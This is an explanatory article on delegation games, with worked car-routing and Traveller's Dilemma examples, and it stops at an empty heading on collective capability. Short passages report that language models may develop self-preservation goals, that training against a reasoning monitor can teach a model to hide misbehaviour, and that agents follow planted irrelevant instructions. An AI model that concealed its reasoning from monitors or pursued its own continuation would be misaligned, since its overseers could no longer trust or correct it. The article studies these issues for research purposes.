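# Delegation Games: How Alignment and Capability Each Affect What People Lose by Acting Through AI Agents

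## What is a delegation game, and what counts as a loss?

A delegation game is a model in which several people or firms, called principals, each hand a decision to an agent, and the agents' choices jointly determine what everyone gets. The agents may be AI systems, managers or other delegates. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, set out the model with AI in mind. Their examples are virtual assistants that schedule a meeting for their users and autonomous vehicles that share a road.

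Such arrangements can fail in two ways. An agent may not act as its principal would wish, or the agents may work badly together even though each serves its principal faithfully. Sourbut and colleagues call the first a problem of control and the second a problem of cooperation. Most earlier research studied one problem at a time, with either a single principal and a single agent or several agents that shared one goal. The delegation game puts both problems into one framework for studying how much the principals lose and why. Defining that loss requires some game theory.

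### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several players make choices that together determine the outcome. A strategy is one of the choices open to a player, and a payoff is a number that represents how a player ranks an outcome. *Game Theory* (Bonanno, 2015) uses the British television show *Golden Balls* as an example. Two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly pick "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that player gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything.

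Bonanno calls this description a game-frame. It lists players, strategies and outcomes but not preferences, and without those nobody can work out what a rational Sarah should do. If Sarah cares only about her own winnings, she never does worse by stealing. If she values fairness and wishes Steven well, she does better by splitting, whatever he picks. The same rules with different preferences make a different game, and the delegation game builds on this fact.

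A player's best reply is a strategy that gives them the highest payoff against what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which everyone is playing a best reply, so no player gains by changing only their own strategy. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) gives the example of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so it is a strictly dominant strategy. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, even though both players would get more if they both cooperated.

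It is also the only outcome of the game that is not Pareto optimal. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome is better for someone and worse for no one. Here mutual cooperation would be better for both players, so both can end up worse off than they could have been even when neither makes a mistake.

Some games have several Nash equilibria. Others have none unless the players can choose at random, such as a game where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. A random choice with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy. Its value is its expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

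### What the payoff numbers mean

Any payoffs in the right order are enough to rank sure outcomes. When players choose at random, they must also rank gambles, and the order of the payoffs is no longer enough. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if a player's ranking of gambles meets certain consistency conditions, the player has a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that the player always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number.

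As Bonanno explains, if a utility function U represents a player's preferences, then so does V = aU + b for any positive number a and any number b, and every utility function that represents those preferences has this form. If three outcomes have utilities 6, 3 and 0, the player is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and a fair coin toss between the other two, since the toss is worth 3 on average. Multiplying each utility by ten and adding five gives 65, 35 and 5. The toss is now worth 35, so the player is still indifferent. Squaring the original utilities gives 36, 9 and 0, which keeps the order but makes the toss worth 18, so these numbers describe a player who prefers the toss.

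So a payoff of 6 for one player and 3 for another does not mean the first player is twice as well off, or even better off. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper on welfare economics with AI delegates, applies this point to delegation. Subtracting a principal's welfare from a delegate's utility measures a real gap only if both are on a common scale. Any measure of how well an agent's preferences match its principal's has to address this problem of scale first.

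### One set of actions, two sets of payoffs

A delegation game combines one set of possible strategies with two sets of payoffs, one for the agents who play and one for the principals, the people they act for. Sourbut and colleagues write it as D = (S, u, û), where S contains every combination of strategies the agents could play, u gives each agent's payoff for each combination, and û gives each principal's payoff. S and u form the agent game, in which the agents make their choices. S and û form the principal game, which records what those choices are worth to the principals.

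Sourbut and colleagues make some simplifying assumptions. Each principal has exactly one agent, and each agent serves exactly one principal. That leaves out the agent with several masters, and it leaves out chains in which one delegate appoints another. (*Post-AGI Economies* handles chains by tracing every delegate back to the principal at the far end.)

They also assume full delegation: only the agents act, and a principal cannot step in, veto a choice or play alongside them. This is a strong assumption about how people use AI. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) compares AI delegates in multi-party negotiation with two weaker forms of help, advisors and coaches. It describes full delegation as still relatively novel in experiments, citing a review of more than 100 studies of humans working with AI, only a small subset of which involved a structured handover of decision authority.

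Finally, both sets of payoffs are fixed before the agents choose, and the principals cannot change them. Each agent chooses once, without first seeing the other's choice. Sourbut and colleagues leave to future work the cases where principals also act and where principals and agents are not paired one to one.

### Two cars and two routes

In the paper's running example, two autonomous cars each carry one passenger and can take either route A, the autobahn, or route B, the beachfront road. A car's payoff reflects the speed and comfort of the journey, and is 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. If both cars take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront. In both tables below, car 1 picks the row and car 2 picks the column, and the first number in each cell is for car 1 or its passenger.

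Payoffs of the agents (the cars):

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Payoffs of the principals (the passengers):

| | Car 2 takes A | Car 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes A** | 2, 3 | 3, 3 |
| **Car 1 takes B** | 4, 6 | 3, 0 |

Passenger 1 most wants the beachfront without the other car, and least wants a congested autobahn. Passenger 2 most wants the autobahn without the other car. Both therefore like outcome BA best, where car 1 takes the beachfront and car 2 takes the autobahn.

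The cars do not produce it. If car 2 takes A, car 1 gets 3 from A and 2 from B. If car 2 takes B, car 1 gets 6 from A and 0 from B. Car 1 does better on A either way, and so does car 2, because their payoffs are symmetric. Both therefore take the autobahn, and AA is the only Nash equilibrium of the agent game.

The passengers end up with 2 and 3, half of the 4 and 6 they would have had under BA. AA is Pareto optimal for the cars, because each of the other three outcomes makes at least one car worse off, but it is not Pareto optimal for the passengers, because BA is better for both.

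The problem is car 1's payoffs. If car 1 had its passenger's payoffs and car 2 stayed the same, car 2 would still take the autobahn, car 1's best reply would be the beachfront, and the outcome would be BA. Car 2's payoffs also differ from its passenger's, but that does no harm here. The difference is that when car 1 takes the autobahn, passenger 2 is indifferent between A and B and car 2 is not.

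### Welfare and regret

To put one number on the loss, Sourbut and colleagues average the payoffs of a group of players. For n players, the welfare of an outcome s is

w(s) = (u₁(s) + u₂(s) + … + uₙ(s)) / n.

"Delegation Games" computes welfare separately for agents and for principals, and writes the principals' welfare as ŵ. Maximal welfare is the highest welfare that any outcome allows. Ideal welfare is the average the players would reach if each could have their own favourite outcome at the same time, even if no single outcome delivers that. Welfare regret is maximal welfare minus the welfare the players actually obtain.

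| Outcome | Agents' welfare | Agents' regret | Principals' welfare | Principals' regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| AB | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| BA | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The agents' maximal welfare is 4, which they reach whenever they take different roads. Randomising cannot raise it, because an average over outcomes is never higher than the best of them. The agents' ideal welfare is 6, since each car's best payoff is 6. The difference of 2 arises because each car wants the autobahn to itself and only one can have it. The principals' maximal welfare is 5, at BA, and their ideal welfare is (4 + 6) / 2, which is also 5. The passengers have no such conflict, since BA gives both of them their best payoff.

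At AA the principals' regret is 2.5, which is the loss the theory is meant to explain. The agents' regret there is 1, so the cars also do worse than they could by their own payoffs. If they could agree to toss a coin for the autobahn, each car would get 4 on average instead of 3.

Welfare regret depends on how one scales each player's payoffs. Adding a constant to one player's payoffs doesn't change the regret, because it raises the maximum and the actual welfare equally, but multiplying them can. Doubling car 2's payoffs leaves its choices the same, but raises the agents' welfare from 4 to 7 at BA and only from 4 to 5 at AB, so the two outcomes are no longer tied. Averaging across players therefore requires a judgement about how much each one counts, which can't be derived from their preferences alone.

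Sourbut and colleagues accept this. They regard average welfare as a good place to start for human principals, though the details are debatable. They are more cautious about artificial agents, because the numbers may represent only the preferences embodied in an agent's behaviour, and one agent's unit may not be worth the same as another's. The loss is affected by whether the agents' weights match those of their principals, and Sourbut and colleagues call this matching calibration.

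A second caution is that regret measures the distance from the best possible outcome, not from what the principals would have achieved by acting for themselves. A positive regret therefore does not prove that delegation caused the loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two people playing for themselves average 1 where 2 was possible, so they have a regret of 1 with no agent involved. In the car example, acting for themselves can give the principals the best possible outcome. Passenger 1 never does worse by taking the beachfront and passenger 2 never does worse by taking the autobahn, so if they chose their own routes on that basis they would reach BA with no regret. Even this is not certain, because the principal game has a second Nash equilibrium at AB, with a regret of 2.

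### How this differs from the employer's problem

Economists have long studied delegation as the principal-agent problem, whose classic form has one employer and one employee. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the background paper for the economics prize awarded to Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, explains that the problem arises when the employee's interests clash with the employer's and the employer cannot observe the employee's actions directly. If the employee always acted in both parties' interest, a fixed salary would be enough. When both conditions hold, the employer has to design a contract, which usually ties pay to an imperfect measure of performance and so exposes the employee to risk. Holmström and Steven Shavell showed separately in 1979 that the best contract uses every outcome that carries information about what the employee did. For instance,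 a manager's pay should depend on the firm's share price relative to those of similar firms, so that it does not reward luck.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies this approach to AI systems in which a supervising agent assigns subtasks to specialised ones. It distinguishes hidden information, which an agent has about its own type before delegation, from hidden action, which the principal cannot observe afterwards.

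The basic delegation game has several principals instead of one, and it leaves out contracts, wages and hidden effort. An employer whose only employee is competent and shares the employer's interests has no principal-agent problem, but two principals with equally loyal and competent agents can still lose heavily if the agents face each other in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents can also pursue their own preferences badly, so incompetence can cause a loss without any clash of interests.

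The model does not specify where an agent's preferences come from, and writers on AI disagree about this. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that human agents have their own values, whereas an AI agent has only the objectives that people program into it, so misalignment arises because nobody can specify an objective completely and correctly. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* points instead to unintended goals that emerge in language models, such as self-preservation. Both accounts fit the delegation game equally well because welfare is calculated from the payoffs alone.

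Sourbut and colleagues treat the agents as given and leave aside how principals respond to one another's choice of agent. In the economics of strategic delegation, a principal picks the agent, or sets its incentives, based on how it expects the other players to react. A difference between the agent's preferences and the principal's is a possible source of loss when the agent is given, but a principal who can choose may pick an agent because of that difference.

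## How can an agent's alignment be measured apart from its capability?

When car 1 joins car 2 on the autobahn, its passenger gets 2 instead of the 4 that the beachfront would have given. This loss has two possible explanations. Car 1 may have the payoffs in the agents' table and be acting on them perfectly, or it may have exactly its passenger's payoffs and be acting on them as badly as it can. The choice of road and the loss are the same either way, but better route planning would help only in the second case.

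Sourbut and colleagues measure alignment and capability separately. Individual alignment is how closely an agent's preferences match those of its own principal. Individual capability is how well the agent acts on its preferences, whatever they are.

### Why results are not enough

The same problem comes up in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. When researchers began to learn the reward from human data instead of writing it by hand, they usually tested it by training a program on it and watching what the program did. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, pointed out that a good reward can fail this test if the training goes badly, and that a wrong reward can pass it. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the program has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is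 available, the program picks it and nobody notices the error. If A becomes unavailable, the program picks C, which the user likes least.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives a recent example of programs that scored well but behaved badly. On the walking and crawling tasks of a benchmark for simulated humanoid robots, 9 of 67 trained programs earned more than 75% of the reward, and human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. There were only two raters, both authors of the paper, but they also wrote programs by hand that earned a similar reward by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

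Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that harm is not a reliable sign of misalignment, since an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to cause none. If every harmful outcome counts as evidence of misalignment, then misalignment explains every failure and the explanation can't be tested. Großmann proposes fixing the target of alignment in advance, much as a court judges negligence by what the defendant could have known at the time. The delegation game does this by specifying the principals' payoffs before anyone plays. It doesn't resolve Großmann's further doubt that human values vary too much between people, and change too much over time, to supply a single fixed target.

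### Turning payoffs into an alignment score

Raw payoffs are a poor basis for comparison because many different sets of numbers represent the same preferences, so identical preferences can look different. Opposite preferences can also look similar, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues note in *STARC* (2023). Shrinking any set of payoffs and its negative towards zero makes the distance between them as small as one likes, although the preferences stay exactly opposite.

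Sourbut and colleagues deal with this by standardising the payoffs first. Write a player's payoffs u as a list with one number per outcome. Subtract a central value c(u), such as the mean or the midpoint between the highest and lowest payoff, which removes any constant that someone has added. Then divide by the length of the resulting list, as given by a norm m, which removes any multiplication:

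u_ν = (u − c(u)) / m(u − c(u)).

A norm is a rule for measuring the length of a list of numbers. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squares, and the maximum norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs. Two players now have the same standardised list exactly when they have the same preferences over all gambles. Individual alignment is 1 minus half the distance between the principal's list and the agent's:

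IA = 1 − ½ m(û_ν − u_ν).

Every standardised list has length 1, so two of them are at most 2 apart. Identical preferences give an alignment of 1 and opposite preferences give 0. An agent that is indifferent between all outcomes instead has a list of all zeros. This list is at distance 1 from that of any principal who has preferences, so the agent's alignment is ½.

The calculation for the two cars uses the midpoint as the central value and the maximum norm as the length. The midpoint is 3 for all four players.

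| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, payoffs | 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Car 1, standardised | 0 | 1 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Passenger 1, payoffs | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Passenger 1, standardised | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car 2, payoffs | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Car 2, standardised | 0 | −1/3 | 1 | −1 |
| Passenger 2, payoffs | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Passenger 2, standardised | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Car 1 and passenger 1 differ most at BA, where the gap is 4/3, so car 1's alignment is 1 − (4/3)/2 = 1/3. Car 2 and passenger 2 differ only at AB, where the gap is 1/3, so car 2's alignment is 1 − (1/3)/2 = 5/6.

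(The paper's appendix prints the central value as half the range, (max − min)/2, but its numbers use the midpoint, (max + min)/2. The two differ only for passenger 1, where half the range is 1 and the midpoint is 3. Half the range could not do the job anyway. Adding a constant to all the payoffs leaves it unchanged, so subtracting it would not remove the constant.)

### The choice of norm

Sourbut and colleagues use the maximum norm here because it gives tidy numbers, but they point out that it breaks their rule that only exactly opposite preferences should give an alignment of 0. Suppose there are three outcomes and the principal's standardised payoffs are (−1, 0, 1). An agent with the opposite payoffs, (1, 0, −1), is at the greatest possible distance, 2, so its alignment is 0. An agent with payoffs (1, 1, −1) is also at distance 2, even though its preferences are not the exact opposite.

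A strictly convex norm rules this out. The Euclidean norm is strictly convex because the points at distance 1 from the centre form a round surface, whereas under the maximum norm they form a box with flat sides. Under any norm, two lists of length 1 are at most 1 + 1 = 2 apart. If the norm is strictly convex, they are 2 apart only when they point in exactly opposite directions.

The measure must also use the same norm to standardise payoffs and to calculate distance. If it standardises with the maximum norm but calculates distance with the Euclidean norm, the opposite agent in the example is 2.83 away and the agent with payoffs (1, 1, −1) is 3 away. The agent with partly different preferences then scores as less aligned than the one with opposite preferences.

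With the Euclidean norm and the mean as the central value, the alignment score depends only on ρ, the correlation between the principal's payoffs and the agent's across outcomes:

IA = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2).

For car 1, the correlation is about −0.16 and the alignment is about 0.24. For car 2, they are about 0.98 and 0.90. Changing the norm and the central value therefore lowers car 1's alignment from 0.33 to about 0.24 and raises car 2's from 0.83 to about 0.90, although nobody's preferences have changed.

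An alignment score therefore means little unless one knows which norm produced it, and scores from different norms are not comparable. Changing the norm can even change which of two agents scores higher, because the maximum norm counts only the worst disagreement, while the Euclidean norm adds up all of them. The score is also not a percentage of agreement. Under the Euclidean norm, an agent scores 0.29 if its payoffs are uncorrelated with those of its principal, so car 1, at 0.24, is slightly less aligned than an agent with uncorrelated payoffs.

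### Why outcomes that never happen count

A norm can also give some outcomes more weight than others. Sourbut and colleagues generally give every outcome some weight, even those that rational agents wouldn't reach, where disagreement seems harmless. They do this because the outcomes agents reach depend on how capable the agents are, so if the norm counted only the outcomes rational agents would reach, the alignment score would change whenever capability did. They also argue that the result of a game doesn't alter how far two players' preferences agree.

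Car 2 disagrees with its passenger only about AB, which never happens when both cars play their equilibrium strategies. Under a narrower weighting that gave AB no weight, car 2 would score a perfect 1, even though the disagreement could matter if a change to the roads or to car 1 led to AB. Gleave and colleagues found the same weakness in tests based only on behaviour.

Even if every outcome gets some weight, one must still decide how much each should get. Weighting outcomes by how often they occur has some appeal, because the score then reflects the correlation between the two players' payoffs in actual play. But this requires knowing how the agents will play before measuring whether they are aligned.

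### EPIC and STARC

Sourbut and colleagues built their measure on earlier work that compares reward functions in reinforcement learning. Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which can be computed without a trained program. Reinforcement learning tasks have many steps, so there are more ways than in a single-move game to change the rewards without changing what is best to do. One is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a situation and subtracts it on leaving. EPIC first removes this shaping and then computes √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two rewards over a chosen distribution of situations. A single-move game has no shaping to remove, and alignment under the Euclidean norm equals 1 minus this distance.

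Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance guarantees a small loss. If a program is optimal for reward B, its regret under reward A is at most

16K ‖A‖ D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖A‖ is the overall size of reward A, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. K is large when the chosen spread gives little weight to situations that the optimal programs reach, which is another reason to weight outcomes broadly.

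STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) has the same three steps: remove the differences that don't matter, divide by a norm, and measure a distance. Skalse and colleagues proved that this distance bounds the worst-case regret from below and above, so a small distance is both necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case regret. They measure regret as a share of the range between the best and worst achievable results.

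EPIC, a measure of the distance between reward functions, has been criticised because its guarantee compares the loss with the overall size of the reward, which can be very large even when the agent's actions make little difference. It has also been criticised because it can give a positive distance between reward functions that rank every possible behaviour identically.

Gleave and colleagues observed that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because in some environments actions have no effect and regret is always zero. STARC avoids this problem by accounting for the effects of actions in a particular environment, so a STARC distance measured in one environment may not hold in another.

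Skalse and colleagues tested 223 such measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with actual regret. STARC reached 0.856 with the Euclidean norm and 0.873 with a norm that adds up absolute values. One version of EPIC with maximum norms reached only 0.052. STARC's best-performing norm is not strictly convex, so Sourbut and colleagues would exclude it. Their regret bounds still hold without strict convexity, so someone who only wants to predict losses can reasonably choose the norm that predicts them best.

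### Measuring capability

Individual capability compares what an agent gets with what it could have got, by its own payoffs, while the other agents' strategies stay fixed:

IC = (payoff obtained − worst available payoff) / (best available payoff − worst available payoff).

An agent that plays a best reply has a capability of 1, and one that does as badly as possible has a capability of 0. Suppose car 2 is on the autobahn, so that car 1 gets 3 from the autobahn and 2 from the beachfront. If car 1 takes the autobahn 90% of the time, it gets 2.9 on average and its capability is 0.9. If car 2 is on the beachfront instead, car 1 gets 6 from the autobahn and 0 from the beachfront. Taking the autobahn 90% of the time then gives it 5.4 on average, and its capability is again 0.9. Car 1's mistakes lose it 0.1 on average in the first case and 0.6 in the second, so capability alone does not show how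 much an agent loses through its mistakes.

The capability formula doesn't depend on why an agent makes errors. Many models of imperfect rationality assume a particular cause, such as a fixed chance of a random slip. Under this formula, a car that misreads the map and a car that runs out of computing time have the same capability if they secure the same share of the attainable range. The measure is therefore widely applicable, but a capability score can't be used to predict which mistakes an agent will make.

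Sourbut and colleagues considered two other definitions of capability. One would count the strategies open to an agent, but having fewer options can be an advantage. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other, a driver who cannot swerve forces the other to give way. The other definition would count computing time and memory, but they preferred a measure that doesn't depend on such limits.

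Both alignment and capability depend on which options the model includes, and adding a disastrous option that everyone avoids can make both scores high. Suppose car 1 could also drive off the road, which is worth −100 to the car and to its passenger whatever car 2 does. Under the Euclidean norm, car 1's alignment rises from 0.24 to about 0.98, because the car and its passenger agree about the outcome that affects their payoffs most. Car 1 still takes the autobahn, and its passenger still loses. With car 2 on the autobahn, taking the beachfront was originally the worst car 1 could do by its own payoffs, which gave it a capability of 0. Once driving off the road is an option, the same choice earns 102 of the 103 points between worst and best, so its capability is 0.99.

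### Independent by definition

Sourbut and colleagues call their measures orthogonal, meaning that any combination of values can occur. This covers individual alignment and capability, as well as two collective measures of how the agents relate to one another. The proof uses the fact that alignment depends on the game, while capability depends on how the agents play it. An agent's capability can change without changing the game if the agent plays better or worse. Its alignment can change if the principal's payoffs are replaced while its own stay the same. Alignment is 1 if the principal's payoffs match the agent's, 0 if they are the reverse, and any value in between for suitable payoffs. The principal's payoffs do not affect how the agent plays, so its capability stays the same.

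This result concerns which games are possible. It doesn't show that alignment and capability are unrelated in real AI systems, where the same training may affect both, or that an observer could tell the two apart.

### Hard to separate in data

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing an agent's behaviour is not enough to separate its alignment from its capability. They describe an agent by a reward and a planner, which is the process that turns the reward into behaviour, including any biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and tries to infer both. But any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because the planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

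More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation. If someone tried to serve the agent on this evidence alone, at least one reward they could not rule out would leave them with half or more of the greatest possible regret, whatever they did.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour, in order to rule out far-fetched ones, makes the problem worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, for example that the agent wants nothing and just happens to act this way, or that it is perfectly rational and wants precisely each action it takes. A few lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into either one. A realistic account of a person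 needs a much longer program, because it has to include details such as how strongly irrelevant numbers sway what they will pay for chocolate and for wine.

The argument that realistic accounts are longer is informal, and all of these results assume a reasonable programming language. The result about opposites is firmer. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the correct explanation produces one in which the agent wants the opposite of what it really wants and pursues it exactly backwards. This reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer.

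In a delegation game, an observer who knows the principal's payoffs and the agent's behaviour, but not the agent's payoffs, cannot work out the agent's alignment. Any agent payoffs are consistent with the behaviour if the agent's capability can vary freely. Orthogonality lets capability vary independently of alignment, which also makes the two hard to tell apart in practice.

Even a perfectly capable agent's choices would not be enough to measure its alignment, because they only compare outcomes that the agent can bring about itself. Suppose car 1 has its passenger's payoffs plus 10 whenever car 2 takes the beachfront. Car 1 cannot choose car 2's road, so its best reply is always the same as its passenger's, yet its alignment under the Euclidean norm is only about 0.34. The extra preference would begin to matter if the cars could bargain over who goes where.

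Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer must make assumptions about what counts as rational or what an agent is likely to want, and that these assumptions cannot be derived from data. People routinely judge one another's aims and mistakes and often agree, so they must share such assumptions. Recent attempts to separate alignment failures from capability failures in AI systems each add their own assumption.

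*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) splits a model's errors into bias, where it gives the same wrong answer each time, and variance, where its answers are inconsistent. It treats bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. But faulty reasoning can also cause consistent errors, as human biases show, and Sourbut and colleagues' definition of individual capability covers both consistent and random errors.

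Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, try to hold capability fixed. They gave AI agents computing tasks whose instructions lacked a necessary detail, and put that detail in a file or message the agent would come across, next to an unrelated instruction. The alignment score is how often the agent used the detail, counting only tasks it could solve with full instructions, multiplied by how often it ignored the unrelated instruction. GPT-5.5 solved 73% of the original tasks but scored 23% on alignment, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 70% and scored 72%.

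Agents of similar ability can differ greatly in how they treat irrelevant instructions, but it is less clear whether that is a difference in alignment. Mavali and colleagues attribute low scores to a weak ability to distinguish relevant instructions from irrelevant ones, and an agent whose only goal is to serve its user but cannot make that distinction lacks capability. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) separates alignment from capability differently in its own tests. It attributes the near-zero scores of small open models to a lack of capability, because those models break down before their alignment becomes relevant.

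*ConflictBench* (2026) relies on models' written reasoning. When a model fails to rescue someone in a simulated emergency, another model reads that reasoning. The failure counts as a lack of capability if the first model writes that it wants to help but gives no way of doing so. It counts as misalignment if the model dwells on the downsides of helping. This method works only if the written reasoning reflects the model's actual goals. Großmann cites evidence that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to conceal its misbehaviour.

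## Why can aligned and capable agents still fail their principals?

Suppose every agent has exactly its principal's preferences and always plays a best reply, so that individual alignment and individual capability are both 1. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the principals can still lose almost everything they could lose. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs depend on a small number x. If both agents cooperate, each gets 1 − x/2. If both defect, each gets x/2. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. With x = 0.02, the payoffs of the agents, and of their principals, are:

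| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 0.99, 0.99 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Each agent gets 0.01 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other agent does. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives the principals an average payoff of 0.01 when 0.99 was possible. Their regret is the difference, 0.98, on a scale where 0 means each principal gets their worst payoff and 1 means each gets their best. In general, the regret is 1 − x, so it approaches the full length of the scale as x approaches 0.

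The agents here are already perfectly loyal and rational, so the loss comes from how they relate to one another. Sourbut and colleagues again separate preferences from competence. Collective alignment is how closely the agents' preferences agree, and collective capability is how well they overcome whatever disagreement remains.

### Measuring agreement within a group

Individual alignment compares two lists of standardised payoffs. To extend this to a group, Sourbut and colleagues compare each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's total welfare. Call the length of an agent's payoff list, after subtracting the central value, its magnitude, mᵢ = m(uᵢ − c(uᵢ)). The imaginary agent's payoffs are the sum of all the centred payoffs divided by the sum of the magnitudes:

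μ = Σ (uᵢ − c(uᵢ)) / Σ mᵢ.

Collective alignment is 1 minus the average distance between μ and the agents' standardised payoffs, where each agent counts in proportion to its magnitude:

CA = 1 − Σ (mᵢ / Σ mⱼ) · m(μ − uᵢ,ν).

If all the agents have the same preferences, μ equals each agent's list and the score is 1. If their payoffs cancel out exactly, μ is a list of zeros, each agent's list is at distance 1 from it, and the score is 0.

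The two cars both have a magnitude of 3 under the maximum norm, so μ is just the average of their standardised payoffs.

| | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, standardised | 0 | 1 | −1/3 | −1 |
| Car 2, standardised | 0 | −1/3 | 1 | −1 |
| Welfare-maximising agent, μ | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1 |

Each car is furthest from μ, by 2/3, when the cars take different roads, so their collective alignment is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 (about 0.35 with the Euclidean norm). They agree that sharing the beachfront is the worst outcome but disagree about which car should have the autobahn to itself.

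The same calculation gives the passengers a score of 0.625, well below 1, even though both like the same outcome best. A score of 1 guarantees that a single outcome gives everyone their best payoff, but such an outcome can also exist when the score is lower.

Because of the weighting, the score also depends on the scale of the payoffs. If two agents have exactly opposite preferences and equally large payoffs, their collective alignment is 0. Multiplying the first agent's payoffs by nine raises the score to 0.64, because the total now follows that agent's payoffs closely. Yet both agents' preferences are unchanged, and they will play the same way. Sourbut and colleagues intend this, since they want stronger preferences to count for more. But it means that collective alignment, unlike individual alignment, can't be calculated from preferences alone.

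### When near-perfect agreement is not enough

Conflicting interests between the agents might explain the loss in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, where collective alignment is 0 under the maximum norm and about 0.29 under the Euclidean norm. But a large loss can also occur with little conflict, as in the Traveller's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu devised in 1994.

An airline loses two identical suitcases and asks their owners, separately, what they were worth. Each can claim any whole number of dollars from 1 to 99. If the claims match, the airline pays both in full. If they differ, it treats the lower claim as the true value and pays that amount plus $2 to the traveller who claimed less, and that amount minus $1 to the other. If both claim $99, each gets $99. But if one expects the other to claim $99, claiming $98 pays $100. If the other anticipates the $98 claim, claiming $97 pays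 $99, which beats the $98 from matching. The same reasoning applies at every step down, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $1.

The travellers' interests are nearly identical because their payments never differ by more than $3, whatever they claim. Dividing the payments by 100 gives one game from a family that Sourbut and colleagues use, with k possible claims and x = 1/(k + 1). Under the maximum norm, collective alignment is 1 − 3x, and regret as a share of the range from worst to ideal welfare is 1 − 2x.

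| Possible claims | Collective alignment | Regret, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 999 | 0.997 | 0.998 |

(In the paper's version, both players get nothing if their claims are more than one step apart. This changes neither the equilibrium nor these figures.)

As the number of possible claims grows, the agents approach perfect agreement, but their principals get closer to losing everything. This happens because collective alignment measures the size of disagreements relative to everything at stake, while the incentive to undercut depends only on whether the next lower claim pays slightly more. A disagreement of a few dollars is enough to make the lower claim pay more at every step.

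Agents that agree perfectly can still cause a loss. Suppose two assistants both value a Tuesday meeting at 10, a Friday meeting at 1 and a missed meeting at 0. If each expects the other to pick Friday, its best reply is also Friday, so both picking Friday is a Nash equilibrium with a regret of 9. Game theorists call this an equilibrium selection problem.

A score of 0.97 may seem odd for a game in which rational players drive each other down to $1. *How can we quantify player alignment in 2x2 normal form*, a 2021 question on the forum LessWrong, asked for a number that runs between games of pure conflict and games with a common payoff. Vanessa Kosoy's answer measures alignment from what the players do. Given player A's strategy, it scores B's choice from 0, the worst B could have done for A, to 1, the best. If both travellers claim $1, each scores 0, because any higher claim would have given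 the other $3. If both claim $99, each scores 1.

Kosoy's measure describes how well B served A on that occasion, but it mixes B's preferences with everything else that affects B's choice. Another answer on the same page illustrates the problem with an AI system that can steal from a person who cannot retaliate. If the person became as powerful as the system, the two would face a Prisoner's Dilemma and both reason their way to cooperation. The system would then score as aligned on a measure based on behaviour, although only the person's power had changed. Sourbut and colleagues avoid this by basing their measure on payoffs alone, and they need a separate measure for how the agents act on those payoffs.

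### Collective capability and the price of anarchy

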